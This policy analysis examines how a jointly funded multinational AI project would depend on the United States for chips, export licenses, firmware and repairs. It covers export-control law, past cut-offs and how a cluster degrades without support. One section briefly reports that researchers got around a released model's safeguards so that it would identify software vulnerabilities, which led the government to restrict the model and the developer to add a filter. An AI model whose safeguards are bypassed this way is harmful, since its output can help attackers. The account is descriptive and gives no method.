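# Dependence of a Joint AI Project on One Member's Chips, Export Licenses and Hardware Support

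## What would a joint AI project need from the member that supplies its chips?

In a joint AI project, several governments together fund the development of advanced artificial intelligence and share control over it. Such projects have been modest so far. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative, a research laboratory that will use pooled public computers and private investment, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

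The main equipment in any such project is the accelerator, a chip for the calculations needed to train and run an AI model. Training is the long computation that produces a model, which people then run to get answers. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia. One accelerator does little by itself, so engineers network thousands of them into a cluster that works as a single computer.

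American companies supply almost every accelerator outside China, and the US government controls exports of the advanced ones. Sellers need an export license to ship these to some destinations. An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item, software or technical help abroad. A group of states can therefore own the buildings, employ the researchers and pay for the electricity, but still depend on one government for the chips. The supplying member is the state whose companies or laws control the project's chips and their support, which today is nearly always the United States.

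Even the computers most deliberately designed to be European depend on foreign chips. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes LUMI-AI, a computer for Finland that six countries and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, are funding. France's state-owned Bull will build it with European cooling and a European interconnect (the network that joins the chips), but the chips come from AMD, an American company.

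### Where the chips come from

Making an AI accelerator requires companies in several countries. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their chips largely in the United States, mostly with software from two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC fabricates the chips in Taiwan. For the finest layers, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light and are made only by ASML in the Netherlands. The processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep it busy, and most of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, or computing capacity. Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have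 only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use nuclear goods under international control, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

The United States depends on other countries too. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, points out that American technology companies rely on lithography systems, wafers, memory and production equipment from Europe, Japan and South Korea. But those countries mainly supply the manufacturing stage. If the Netherlands stopped servicing ASML's machines, the world's output of new chips would fall over time, and the Dutch would face the shortage along with everyone else. The US government can target a single buyer because American companies sell the finished chip, write its software and arrange its repair. US export rules also cover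 some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

The usual statistics on AI compute do not capture this. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) says that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The American figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, but Epoch AI was describing where the machines are located. It wrote that the United States *contained* about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters as of May 2025. Counting by owner gives a similar number. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records. It puts the share of AI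 compute since 2022 that has ended up in the United States at 72%, and the share in China at about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself.

The absolute numbers are less reliable. The chart in the *Blueprint* gives the United States 1,079,000 "H100 equivalents" (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip), China 231,000 and the other G7 countries together 79,000. These total about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million, so the chart covers only a small part of existing capacity.

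For a joint project, the origin of the chips matters more than their location or owner, and the American share by origin is higher than any of these figures. China's 10% includes its own chips, and no other country besides the United States makes accelerators in quantity, so roughly nine-tenths of the world's AI compute runs on American designs. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, for example, counts as European compute, but its 24,000 GPUs come from Nvidia.

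### What the supplier can withhold

New chips are the simplest thing to withhold. When orders exceed what TSMC can make, a chip company can put other customers first, by its own choice or under government pressure, without any law requiring it. The project's existing clusters keep running, so the damage is slow, but it compounds. Abecassis and colleagues project, in what they call a rough estimate, that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. A project that matched the leaders in 2026 and received no chips afterwards would have a little over a quarter as much hardware as they do, by cost, in 2028. It would be even further behind in performance, because newer chips do more per dollar.

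The project also needs export licenses, because a willing seller may be unable to ship without them. Chips that the project has ordered and paid for can sit in a warehouse while an official decides on the license. The official can also attach conditions to the license, such as who may use the cluster and for what, which gives the supplying government influence over the project's work without blocking the shipment. Export controls can also cover software and technical help, so a refusal can block support for machines that arrived years ago.

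That support has two parts, the first of which is software. Every accelerator needs firmware, the low-level software that starts and operates it, and usually accepts only firmware that carries its maker's digital signature, so outsiders cannot simply write their own. Drivers and programming libraries run on top of the firmware, and these too come mainly from the maker. Installed software generally keeps working after the maker stops sending updates, but nobody outside the company can then fix flaws in the signed code.

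The other part is maintenance, which includes spare parts, repairs, and engineers who know the machine. In a cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators, some component is always failing, so the need for maintenance is continuous. The supplying member's leverage depends a good deal on the contract. A project that stocks spare parts and has its own staff to install them is less dependent than one that ships every faulty board back to the maker.

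All this assumes that the project owns its cluster. If it rents, the provider can cut off its access, a risk Abecassis and colleagues warn of in an endnote on foreign computing providers. They accept that a joint project may start on rented machines but want it to move off them.

### Three proposals and their gaps

The best-developed plans for a joint project differ most in the role they give the United States. Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leave it out and propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with talent and data but too little compute to keep up with the leading AI developers alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the United States a majority in an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organization that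 ran the first global satellite network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership of allies led by the United States.

| | Abecassis and colleagues | Forethought | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the United States | Outside | Founding member with 52% of votes | Leader, with the final decision |
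| Site of the clusters | Member states, as far as possible | Half in the US, half in other founding states | The US |
| Terms on chips | Assumes continued access | Members may buy frontier chips | Project buys the newest chips, perhaps exclusively |

The *Blueprint* is the plan that states independence as its aim. It warns that states which rent AI from American or Chinese companies could face higher prices, worse service or a full cut-off, and it proposes a model that the members own. Once the members hold the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), no foreign company can take the model away from them. The *Blueprint* also calls for the clusters to be on members' territory and under their control.

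The chips appear in two endnotes. Note 12, attached to a remark that every strategy needs enough computing power, adds, "In practice, this means U.S.-produced GPUs." According to note 18, the plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American sellers, and ending that dependence would require investment in the members' own chip industry. A shorter version for the general public, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, includes neither point.

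Note 18 belongs in the main text, because most of the plan's computing power depends on it. The passage it annotates lists Jupiter's 24,000 GPUs, which are in place, and five planned EU "gigafactories", very large AI data centers that would each have more than 100,000 accelerators by 2027. More than half a million of the plan's chips therefore still had to be delivered. The date has also slipped. The European Commission opened the tender for the gigafactories only on July 30, 2026, and Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028, which gives a supplier more time to change its mind.

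The *Blueprint* argues against trying to end every dependence at once, and it expects advanced AI to speed up progress in the rest of the technology, presumably including chips. This could work, but only if the project gets its advanced AI before a cut-off, and new chip factories take years to build even with excellent designs. A better defense of the *Blueprint* is that its plan would make a cut-off take effect more slowly. A foreign company can switch off access to its model in minutes, whereas a cluster that the members own would keep running after the last delivery, for a while at least.

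The gap is serious because the United States would supply the chips without being a member. It would have no seat, no share in the results and no commitments to the project, and it might well regard the project as a competitor. Brookings expects that even a carefully framed coalition of middle powers would provoke a reaction, and lists threats to put license conditions on advanced GPUs, tighter rules on the use of American cloud services, and pressure through security relationships. It also discusses a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, to governments that had endorsed an American statement on AI. Under the draft, countries in Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was a Chinese organization, and Reuters could not establish whether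 the letter would be sent. But Japan, South Korea and the EU, the obvious members of a project like the one in the *Blueprint*, have all signed up to Pax Silica.

MacAskill starts from the opposite worry, that the United States will build AGI inside the project and then keep it. The founders are the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought proposes two technical safeguards against an American takeover. The leaders of all founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centers, and each founder would hold a part of the encrypted weights, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

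These guards address theft of the result but do little to secure supply. A kill switch lets the Dutch or Japanese government stop the computers, which does not help a government whose computers are already stopping for lack of chips. Belfield mentions a related device, chips that start a training run only after all parties have approved it cryptographically, and describes it as a way of distributing a veto. A veto can keep the United States from going on alone, but it does not provide the other members with spare parts.

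The voting rules do not protect the other members either. The United States has 52% of the votes, so it can pass ordinary decisions alone. It can also block the most important decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders share 15%, under 2% each on average. The draft treaty promises members the "ability to purchase frontier chips", but it sets no terms for delivery dates, firmware or repairs and has no provision for an American export rule that forbids the sale. Members also give up their fallback, because they agree not to train models using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's approval.

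The design does weaken the motive for a cut-off, because the United States would own about half of the project's earnings and would damage its own investment by cutting off the foreign half of the clusters. The chip-supply founders could also retaliate. Forethought lists their threat to withhold lithography machines as one way to bring Washington into negotiations before the treaty exists, and they could still make that threat after signing. However, Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, is not a founder, because MacAskill wants to keep open the option of including China. The note is a work in progress, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" by its own account, and the supply terms look like one of the specifics that a real negotiation would have to fill in.

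Belfield's model is the Joint Strike Fighter program, which produced the F-35. The United States leads the program, allies share the cost, and an ally's contribution affects how much technology it receives and how early. Belfield adds that the program is notorious for delays and overspending. In the AI version, the clusters are in the United States, where American security agencies protect them, and the US government makes decisions after consulting its allies. Keeping the clusters there removes most of the supply problem for training. Chips that never leave the country need no export license, the makers' engineers are close by, and the US government would have to sabotage its own project to cause a shortage.

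The allies' exposure moves to a later stage. They have paid for a machine in somebody else's territory and need to be able to use the model. Belfield describes two ways to provide that. Users in allied countries could reach the model over the internet, but the operator could disconnect them. Or the project could give the weights to licensed bodies in each member state, which would run the model on their own clusters. Those clusters need accelerators, and Belfield suggests that the project sell on its older ones once it has finished training with them. The allies would then depend again on export licenses, firmware and spare parts, this time for second-hand hardware.

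Belfield relies on the possibility that an unhappy ally could leave to keep Washington considerate. That is weak protection for a country that has already invested in facilities in Texas or Virginia. Belfield's stronger point is that the allies could pool Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian chip factories, and Canadian and French electricity in a project without the United States. But the paper calls this a second-best option, mostly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American defense.

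A further difficulty is that both plans that include Washington use chip supply to enforce their rules. Belfield would pair the partnership with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Forethought would exclude countries that train large models without permission from AI-related trade. This is reasonable, since it is hard to see what else would hold back a reckless government. But if the partners help build a system that can reliably deny chips to a rule-breaker, it can also deny them to a partner in a trade dispute.

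A project that used Chinese chips to avoid these problems would depend on China instead for chips, export permission, firmware and repairs. Such a project could involve some members of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Brookings. They could build a joint cluster on accelerators from Huawei, China's leading maker, but supply would be limited. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Chinese companies want those chips too, so foreign partners could go without even if Beijing never decided to cut them off. Because memory is a bottleneck, the United States and South Korea would also still have some influence over how many chips the project received.

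## What can the supplying government stop, and how fast has it done so?

The United States controls exports of AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and some transfers within a foreign country. Officials can stop a delivery only if US law covers the chip and requires a license for that delivery. They can then refuse the license or revoke one they have already granted.

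### Which chips US law covers

US export controls can apply to a chip that never enters the United States, such as one shipped from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to a data center in Finland. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Practically every advanced chip qualifies, because its designers used American software and its factory uses American equipment.

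Commerce has used the rule to control what foreign factories supply to their own customers. It added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that face special license requirements. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a US license to send those developers the finished chips they had designed.

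For advanced AI chips, the rule applies to every destination. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that Commerce kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while deleting most of the AI diffusion rule, an earlier attempt to regulate chip sales everywhere. A chip shipped from Taiwan to France is therefore subject to US law, although the delivery normally needs no license today. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that using the rule broadly against friendly countries would be diplomatically and strategically risky, since Japan and the Netherlands could respond by cooperating less on controls against China.

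### When a delivery needs a license

Whether a delivery needs a license depends on its destination, recipient and use. Exporters need one to ship advanced AI chips to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to another group that includes the Gulf states and Central Asia. Since November 19, 2026, they have also needed one for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. France, Germany, Japan and Canada are on none of these lists. A joint project among such countries mostly has no license for Washington to revoke, so Washington would have to impose a new license requirement before it could cut off deliveries.

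One way to create a requirement is to publish a rule. US agencies must usually publish a draft first and invite comments, but the law exempts rules that involve military or foreign affairs. Commerce can therefore issue an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once, and invite comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 19, makes expanding the list of five countries easier still, because the Secretary of Commerce can add any country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

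The other way is an is-informed letter, by which Commerce imposes a license requirement on a named company without a new public rule. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such letters take effect immediately, and that Commerce had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. One legal basis is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

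A letter is better suited than a rule to cutting off one project. Commerce could write to Nvidia and AMD and require a license for deliveries to a single buyer, while every other customer in the same country kept receiving chips. The project might learn of the letter from an account manager or when a delivery did not arrive. Officials would need to claim some risk of diversion, but that has not been much of an obstacle. In June 2026 Commerce used the same provision to require a license for every foreign person, including those from allied countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented.

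### Refusing a license and taking one back

Once a delivery needs a license, the exporter applies and waits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets a limit of 90 calendar days for resolving an application or referring it to the president. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review it, and an agency that objects can take the dispute through three levels of committee. The 90-day count can pause while officials check the buyer, seek written assurances from the buyer's government, consult other governments or negotiate conditions. Officials could have reason to do most of these for a cluster owned by half a dozen governments, so the real wait may be much longer than 90 days.

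When the Commerce Department plans to deny an export license, it must give the exporter its legal basis in writing and, as far as national security allows, its specific reasons. The exporter has 20 days to respond before the denial and 45 days to appeal once it is final.

Section 750.8, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, allows the government to revise, suspend or revoke any export license, in whole or in part, "without notice". The government can stop a shipment at any stage. If the goods are already at sea, it can order their return or have the carrier unload them at any port of call. The section does not provide for a hearing or compensation for the buyer.

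Until 2011, Commerce could stop licensed exports only when it knew that somebody had violated the regulations or was about to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) deleted that condition. Commerce explained in the notice that the government may also need to stop licensed exports in which it later acquires an interest, "including a foreign policy interest". A project can therefore lose its license because relations between the governments have worsened, even if it has complied with every term. Commerce presented the change as a clarification, to match an existing provision on license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain items without applying for a license. Those exceptions are therefore no safer than licenses, and neither is validated end-user status, a standing permission that some foreign buyers hold. Commerce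 did not ask for comments on the amendment and made it effective on March 2, 2011, five days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

### From the order to the repair

These powers affect a cluster differently at each stage of its life.

| Stage | What the US government can do |
|---|---|
| Chips not yet shipped | Impose a license requirement by rule or letter, then delay, refuse, set conditions or revoke |
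| Chips in transit | Stop the shipment, or order its return or unloading |
| Installed chips | Require a license before the owner moves them abroad, transfers them or changes their use |
| Software updates | Require a license before the maker offers a download abroad |
| Repair work | Require a license for spare parts and for technical instructions |

Chips in transit are more exposed to a license revocation than to a new rule. New rules often exempt goods that have already left the factory, and the November 2026 rule gives qualifying shipments 30 days to arrive. Section 750.8, which covers revocations, has no such allowance.

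None of these provisions lets Washington order a foreign owner to switch off a cluster, but US law still applies to the chips after they are sold. Morrison Foerster note that the November rule covers later resales and changes of use, and applies to whoever holds the chip, even if they had no part in the original purchase. This matters to a joint project that plans to absorb its members' national computers. If a company in Singapore hands its cluster over to a new international body, the handover is probably a transfer that needs an American license, even if the chips stay where they are.

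Export rules treat downloading software differently from using it remotely. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that Commerce has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. Using software that stays on an American server has generally not counted, provided that the user receives no code, license key or controlled technical information. Firmware and drivers have to run on the cluster itself, so supplying them to a cluster abroad counts as an export.

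Repairs can involve exports of both goods and technology. The goods include replacement boards and faulty boards that the maker repairs in the United States and returns. US law defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. That may include a repair manual, or the advice an engineer in California gives a technician in Finland by telephone to fix a fault.

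A halt to chip deliveries also stops updates and repairs only if officials in Washington include them. A letter that named only chips would not stop driver updates, while the November rule covers chips and the associated software and technology. A project's lawyers should therefore read the list of controlled items in any new measure first.

### The diffusion rule and the 2026 draft

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost without restriction, and countries under an arms embargo could buy practically none. According to the Carnegie Endowment, every other country could import the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Data center companies that met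 strict security and reporting standards could exceed these caps, but even they could not build the largest clusters in much of the world.

The middle group contained Israel, India, Switzerland, Portugal, Poland and much of Eastern Europe, so the rule divided the European Union. Of the seven states that launched the European Future AI Initiative in December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands are on the list of trusted partners in Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models*, but Luxembourg and Poland are not. A single EU gigafactory in Poland, with more than 100,000 accelerators, would have exceeded the country's cap even if the cap had been doubled. The rule also restricted the weights of models trained on very large clusters to companies and bodies from the favored countries, so a Polish ministry might have needed American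 permission to store a model that Poland had helped pay for.

In May 2025 the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allies, announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, most of whose obligations were due to begin on May 15. The rule's text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, although people usually describe the announcement as a rescission. This caused some confusion because the rule had moved an older license requirement, for companies with headquarters or parents in China and similar countries, to another section of the regulations. Exporters asked whether that requirement still applied now that it was part of an unenforced rule. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Commerce had to issue guidance confirming that it did.

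The next attempt was broader and ended sooner. In early 2026 Commerce drafted a regulation that would have required companies to get US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. A notice posted on the White House budget office's website on Friday, March 13, showed that Commerce had withdrawn it. An administration official told reporters that the text was a draft and the discussions had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The rule may have been further along than that, since agencies normally send a regulation to the budget office for review shortly before they publish it. Chips for a project in France or Japan do not now need an export license. The draft would have required one, which Washington could have granted, conditioned or revoked.

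### Eighteen days in June

The fastest withdrawal so far involved AI models rather than chips. On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. That day it also released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to selected organizations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and a report of this reached the government.

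At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, as the think tank CEPA points out, but this did not prevent the restriction.

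Restoring access took longer and happened in stages. On June 26 Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, which let Anthropic restore it to some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists the company's promises to give the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of misuse and a "significant" amount of computing power for testing. The Tunisian technology site Noqta (2026) reported that Commerce, in its final letter, reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

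The letter's legal basis was weak in one respect, which was its application to models that people use over the internet. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and in June 2026 a bill to give it authority over remote access was still before Congress. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's powers. These objections would not help a joint project that lost access to chips. Export controls ordinarily cover physical shipments, so a similar letter about chips would be harder to challenge in court.

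Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that "kill switch", the term European politicians used for the episode, does not fit. In this account, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they used export control because it was the strongest tool at hand, and export control happens to distinguish between Americans and foreigners. This is persuasive about the motive, but it explains the shutdown better than the recovery. When the government began to decide who could be trusted, it started with American organizations, which had Mythos 5 back on June 26. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

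Christakis also accepts that one government's decision removed the models from the whole world at short notice. This point matters most for a dependent project, because a partner can lose access without being the target. Officials reportedly gave the company ninety minutes and did not notify the allies.

### What the November rule does to existing data centers

The rule of November 19, 2026, is the only one of these measures still in force. Commerce released the text a few days before it took effect, and companies can comment until January 19, 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A government seeking an exception may therefore find that the licensing officials it usually deals with had little say in it.

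The first part concerns the five added countries, which Commerce chose because it considers the risk of smuggling there higher than normal. Singapore's inclusion is the most striking, because it belongs to Pax Silica, Washington's own group, and had joined its first summit. A Singaporean owner can keep running the accelerators it has, but it now needs a license to add more, even through a transfer within the country. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files certain reports. American cloud companies can therefore expand in Singapore more easily than Singaporean ones, which pushes any project there toward renting from Americans instead of owning its machines.

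The second part applies worldwide and is the one relevant to existing European or Japanese clusters. It covers data centers that provide large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly supplies such a data center with advanced chips, or with the related software or technology, needs a license. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of computing power. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, which is less than one percent of a gigafactory with 100,000 accelerators. The rule adds up the capacity of data centers that are linked and work as one, so a joint project with clusters in several countries might well count as a single data center.

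Commerce had said since 2009 that this business was outside its control, and data centers signed contracts on that understanding. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's claims about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful are open to dispute.

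Commerce threatens to withhold the owner's next delivery, along with the software and technical help that the installed chips need. It does not claim that it can turn off chips in a foreign building or send anyone to remove them. Its leverage over a running cluster therefore depends on how much the owner still needs from the United States. A project that expects to double its capacity every year has to obey almost at once, while an owner that has finished buying and can maintain the machine alone has much less to fear.

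Host governments can also lose access because of what others do on their territory. Commerce wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The possible consequences it listed included import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. A joint project in such a country could lose its supply because of smuggling it had no part in.

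The third part affects chip designers in countries that face a license requirement. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise by an accepted method, and the rule removes some of those methods for these designers. If Commerce added a member of a joint project to its list, it would be harder for that country to buy Nvidia's chips and for its companies to have their own chips made in Taiwan.

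### Are cut-offs of partners too rare and short to matter?

There is a good case for calm, because three of the measures stopped no chips on their way to an ally. Commerce never enforced the diffusion rule, withdrew the worldwide draft before publication and lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. Even the November rule came with some warning for at least part of the list. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2025 that the administration seemed ready to restrict Malaysia and Thailand, so buyers there had about 18 months to place orders early.

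But the US government reversed itself for reasons that might not apply to a joint project. American chip companies lobbied against the diffusion rule because it would have cost them sales across most of the world. In June, American customers lost access to the models along with everyone else, and Rozenshtein observed within days that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A letter that stopped deliveries to one foreign project would inconvenience hardly any Americans. As long as demand for accelerators exceeds supply, Nvidia could sell the same chips to another buyer within the week. The member governments would protest, but without the allies in American business who helped end the earlier measures.

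The record is also too short to settle much. It covers four measures over less than two years, and the most recent is still in force. Nobody can yet say whether Commerce will grant licenses to Singapore within a week or leave the applications undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported only that Singapore was reviewing the rule.

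Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), by contrast, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that even a brief interruption does serious harm. In their view, access to the most capable models has become part of national cyber defense, and the supplying state can end that access within days, even for allies. Businesses that had built the two Anthropic models into their daily operations had to stop in the middle of tasks, and usually had no claim under their contracts.

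That evidence does not apply directly to chips, because installed accelerators keep working. Suppose a project receives 100,000 chips a year, delivered evenly. An 18-day halt would hold up about 5,000 of them, a manageable delay. It becomes serious if the seller gives the project's place in the queue to another customer, or if the missing delivery contains the parts that connect the rest of the cluster. A short halt in updates or repairs could be worse than a short halt in chips, depending on what breaks during it.

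Woodward and Rogoyski's stronger argument is about how partners respond afterwards. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, in 2000, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility alone helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Russia and China built or revived theirs, and together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. A joint AI project could suffer in the same way even if its chip supply were never cut. Members who doubt the supply will hold back money for national alternatives or insist on expensive reserves, leaving the project less to spend on its work.

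An accidental cut-off seems more likely than a deliberate one, and it could last longer. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment warned that if Washington required licenses widely and negotiated terms country by country, it would face thousands of decisions that it lacked the staff to make. Exports could then stop "by accident rather than design". A similar delay occurred on a small scale when Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 waited months for chip licenses while the US and Emirati governments talked. Even without a minister's decision, an ordinary application that takes its full 90 days holds up a shipment five times as long as the June letter kept Fable 5 offline. The draft that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 would have put every ally's orders into the licensing queue at once.

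## What happens to a running cluster when updates, spare parts and repairs stop?

Today's accelerators can start and compute without any message from their maker, so a cluster keeps working on the day its supplier cuts it off. The harm comes later, as parts break, subscriptions expire and software ages. If a joint project that owns 100,000 Nvidia accelerators were cut off from new chips, parts, updates and technical help all at once, it would lose Nvidia's online services within hours and some of its security within months, but its existing chips would last for years.

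### The first day and the first month

A training run in progress would continue through the first day. The firmware and drivers are on the project's own disks. Nvidia's standard data-center driver and CUDA, the software for programming its GPUs, do not check for a paid license.

The project would lose the services that Nvidia runs on its own computers. Nvidia would stop answering support requests, and downloads would fail. The project would also lose Fleet Intelligence, a free service that Nvidia uses to monitor the health and integrity of customers' GPUs (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). Other online services help owners confirm that a chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. Governments sharing a cluster might rely on those checks to keep their data private from one another, and would then have to use records they had saved earlier.

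Saved copies matter for firmware too, because a recent Nvidia GPU loads part of its firmware from the driver package each time the driver starts. If a server's disk fails, technicians need a copy of that package that works with the rest of the cluster. The project can protect itself at almost no cost by archiving every version in use.

On the first day of a cutoff, the project might also lose the boards it has already sent to the maker for repair, because the US government could stop their return. If 9% of the chips develop a fault each year and a repair takes four weeks, about 700 chips are away at any time.

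Technicians would be the first to notice the missing parts, during the first month. Large clusters break down often. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, about one every three hours. The chips in such a run work in step, so a single fault can stop all of them until the operators swap in a healthy server and restart from the last saved state. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

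This routine works only while there are healthy servers to swap in. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that large systems need 5% to 20% more capacity than their jobs use to cover GPU failures. A project without that margin would have to run smaller jobs almost immediately.

Many of the parts that break are ordinary ones, such as fans, power supplies, disks and optical transceivers (the plugs that turn electrical signals into light). These come from many manufacturers, some outside the United States. The server builder often does the repairs, and for a European machine that may be a European company such as Bull. Its staff can change a pump or a power supply without Nvidia's help. But when a GPU fails, they normally replace the whole module or board, which only Nvidia can supply.

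Network equipment fails less often, but one fault can affect more machines. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. Each month, 0.057% of the links between its servers and their nearest switches fail, and 0.051% of those switches crash or have critical errors. A cluster with 100,000 such links would lose about 57 a month. A failed switch can disconnect every server that depends on it, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches.

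The choice of network affects how long the cluster can last. Nvidia makes nearly all the equipment for InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, so a project that uses it would lose its supply of both chips and switches in the same cut-off. Ethernet switches come from more companies, including some in Europe and Asia, though many contain American chips.

### The first year

Some paid software will probably have expired by the end of the first year. Nvidia sells its business software by subscription, usually for one or several years. According to Nvidia's documentation, virtual GPU software, which divides a chip among several users, performs worse if a machine cannot obtain a license. A license server in the project's own building can issue licenses until the subscription ends, but the project then needs Nvidia to renew it. A project can avoid most of this by scheduling its work with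 free, open-source programs, if it chooses them before building the cluster.

Security is harder to maintain. Nvidia regularly fixes flaws in its drivers and firmware. After a cut-off, the project would no longer receive those fixes, but both the project and anyone who wanted to steal its models would still learn of new flaws from Nvidia's public notices.

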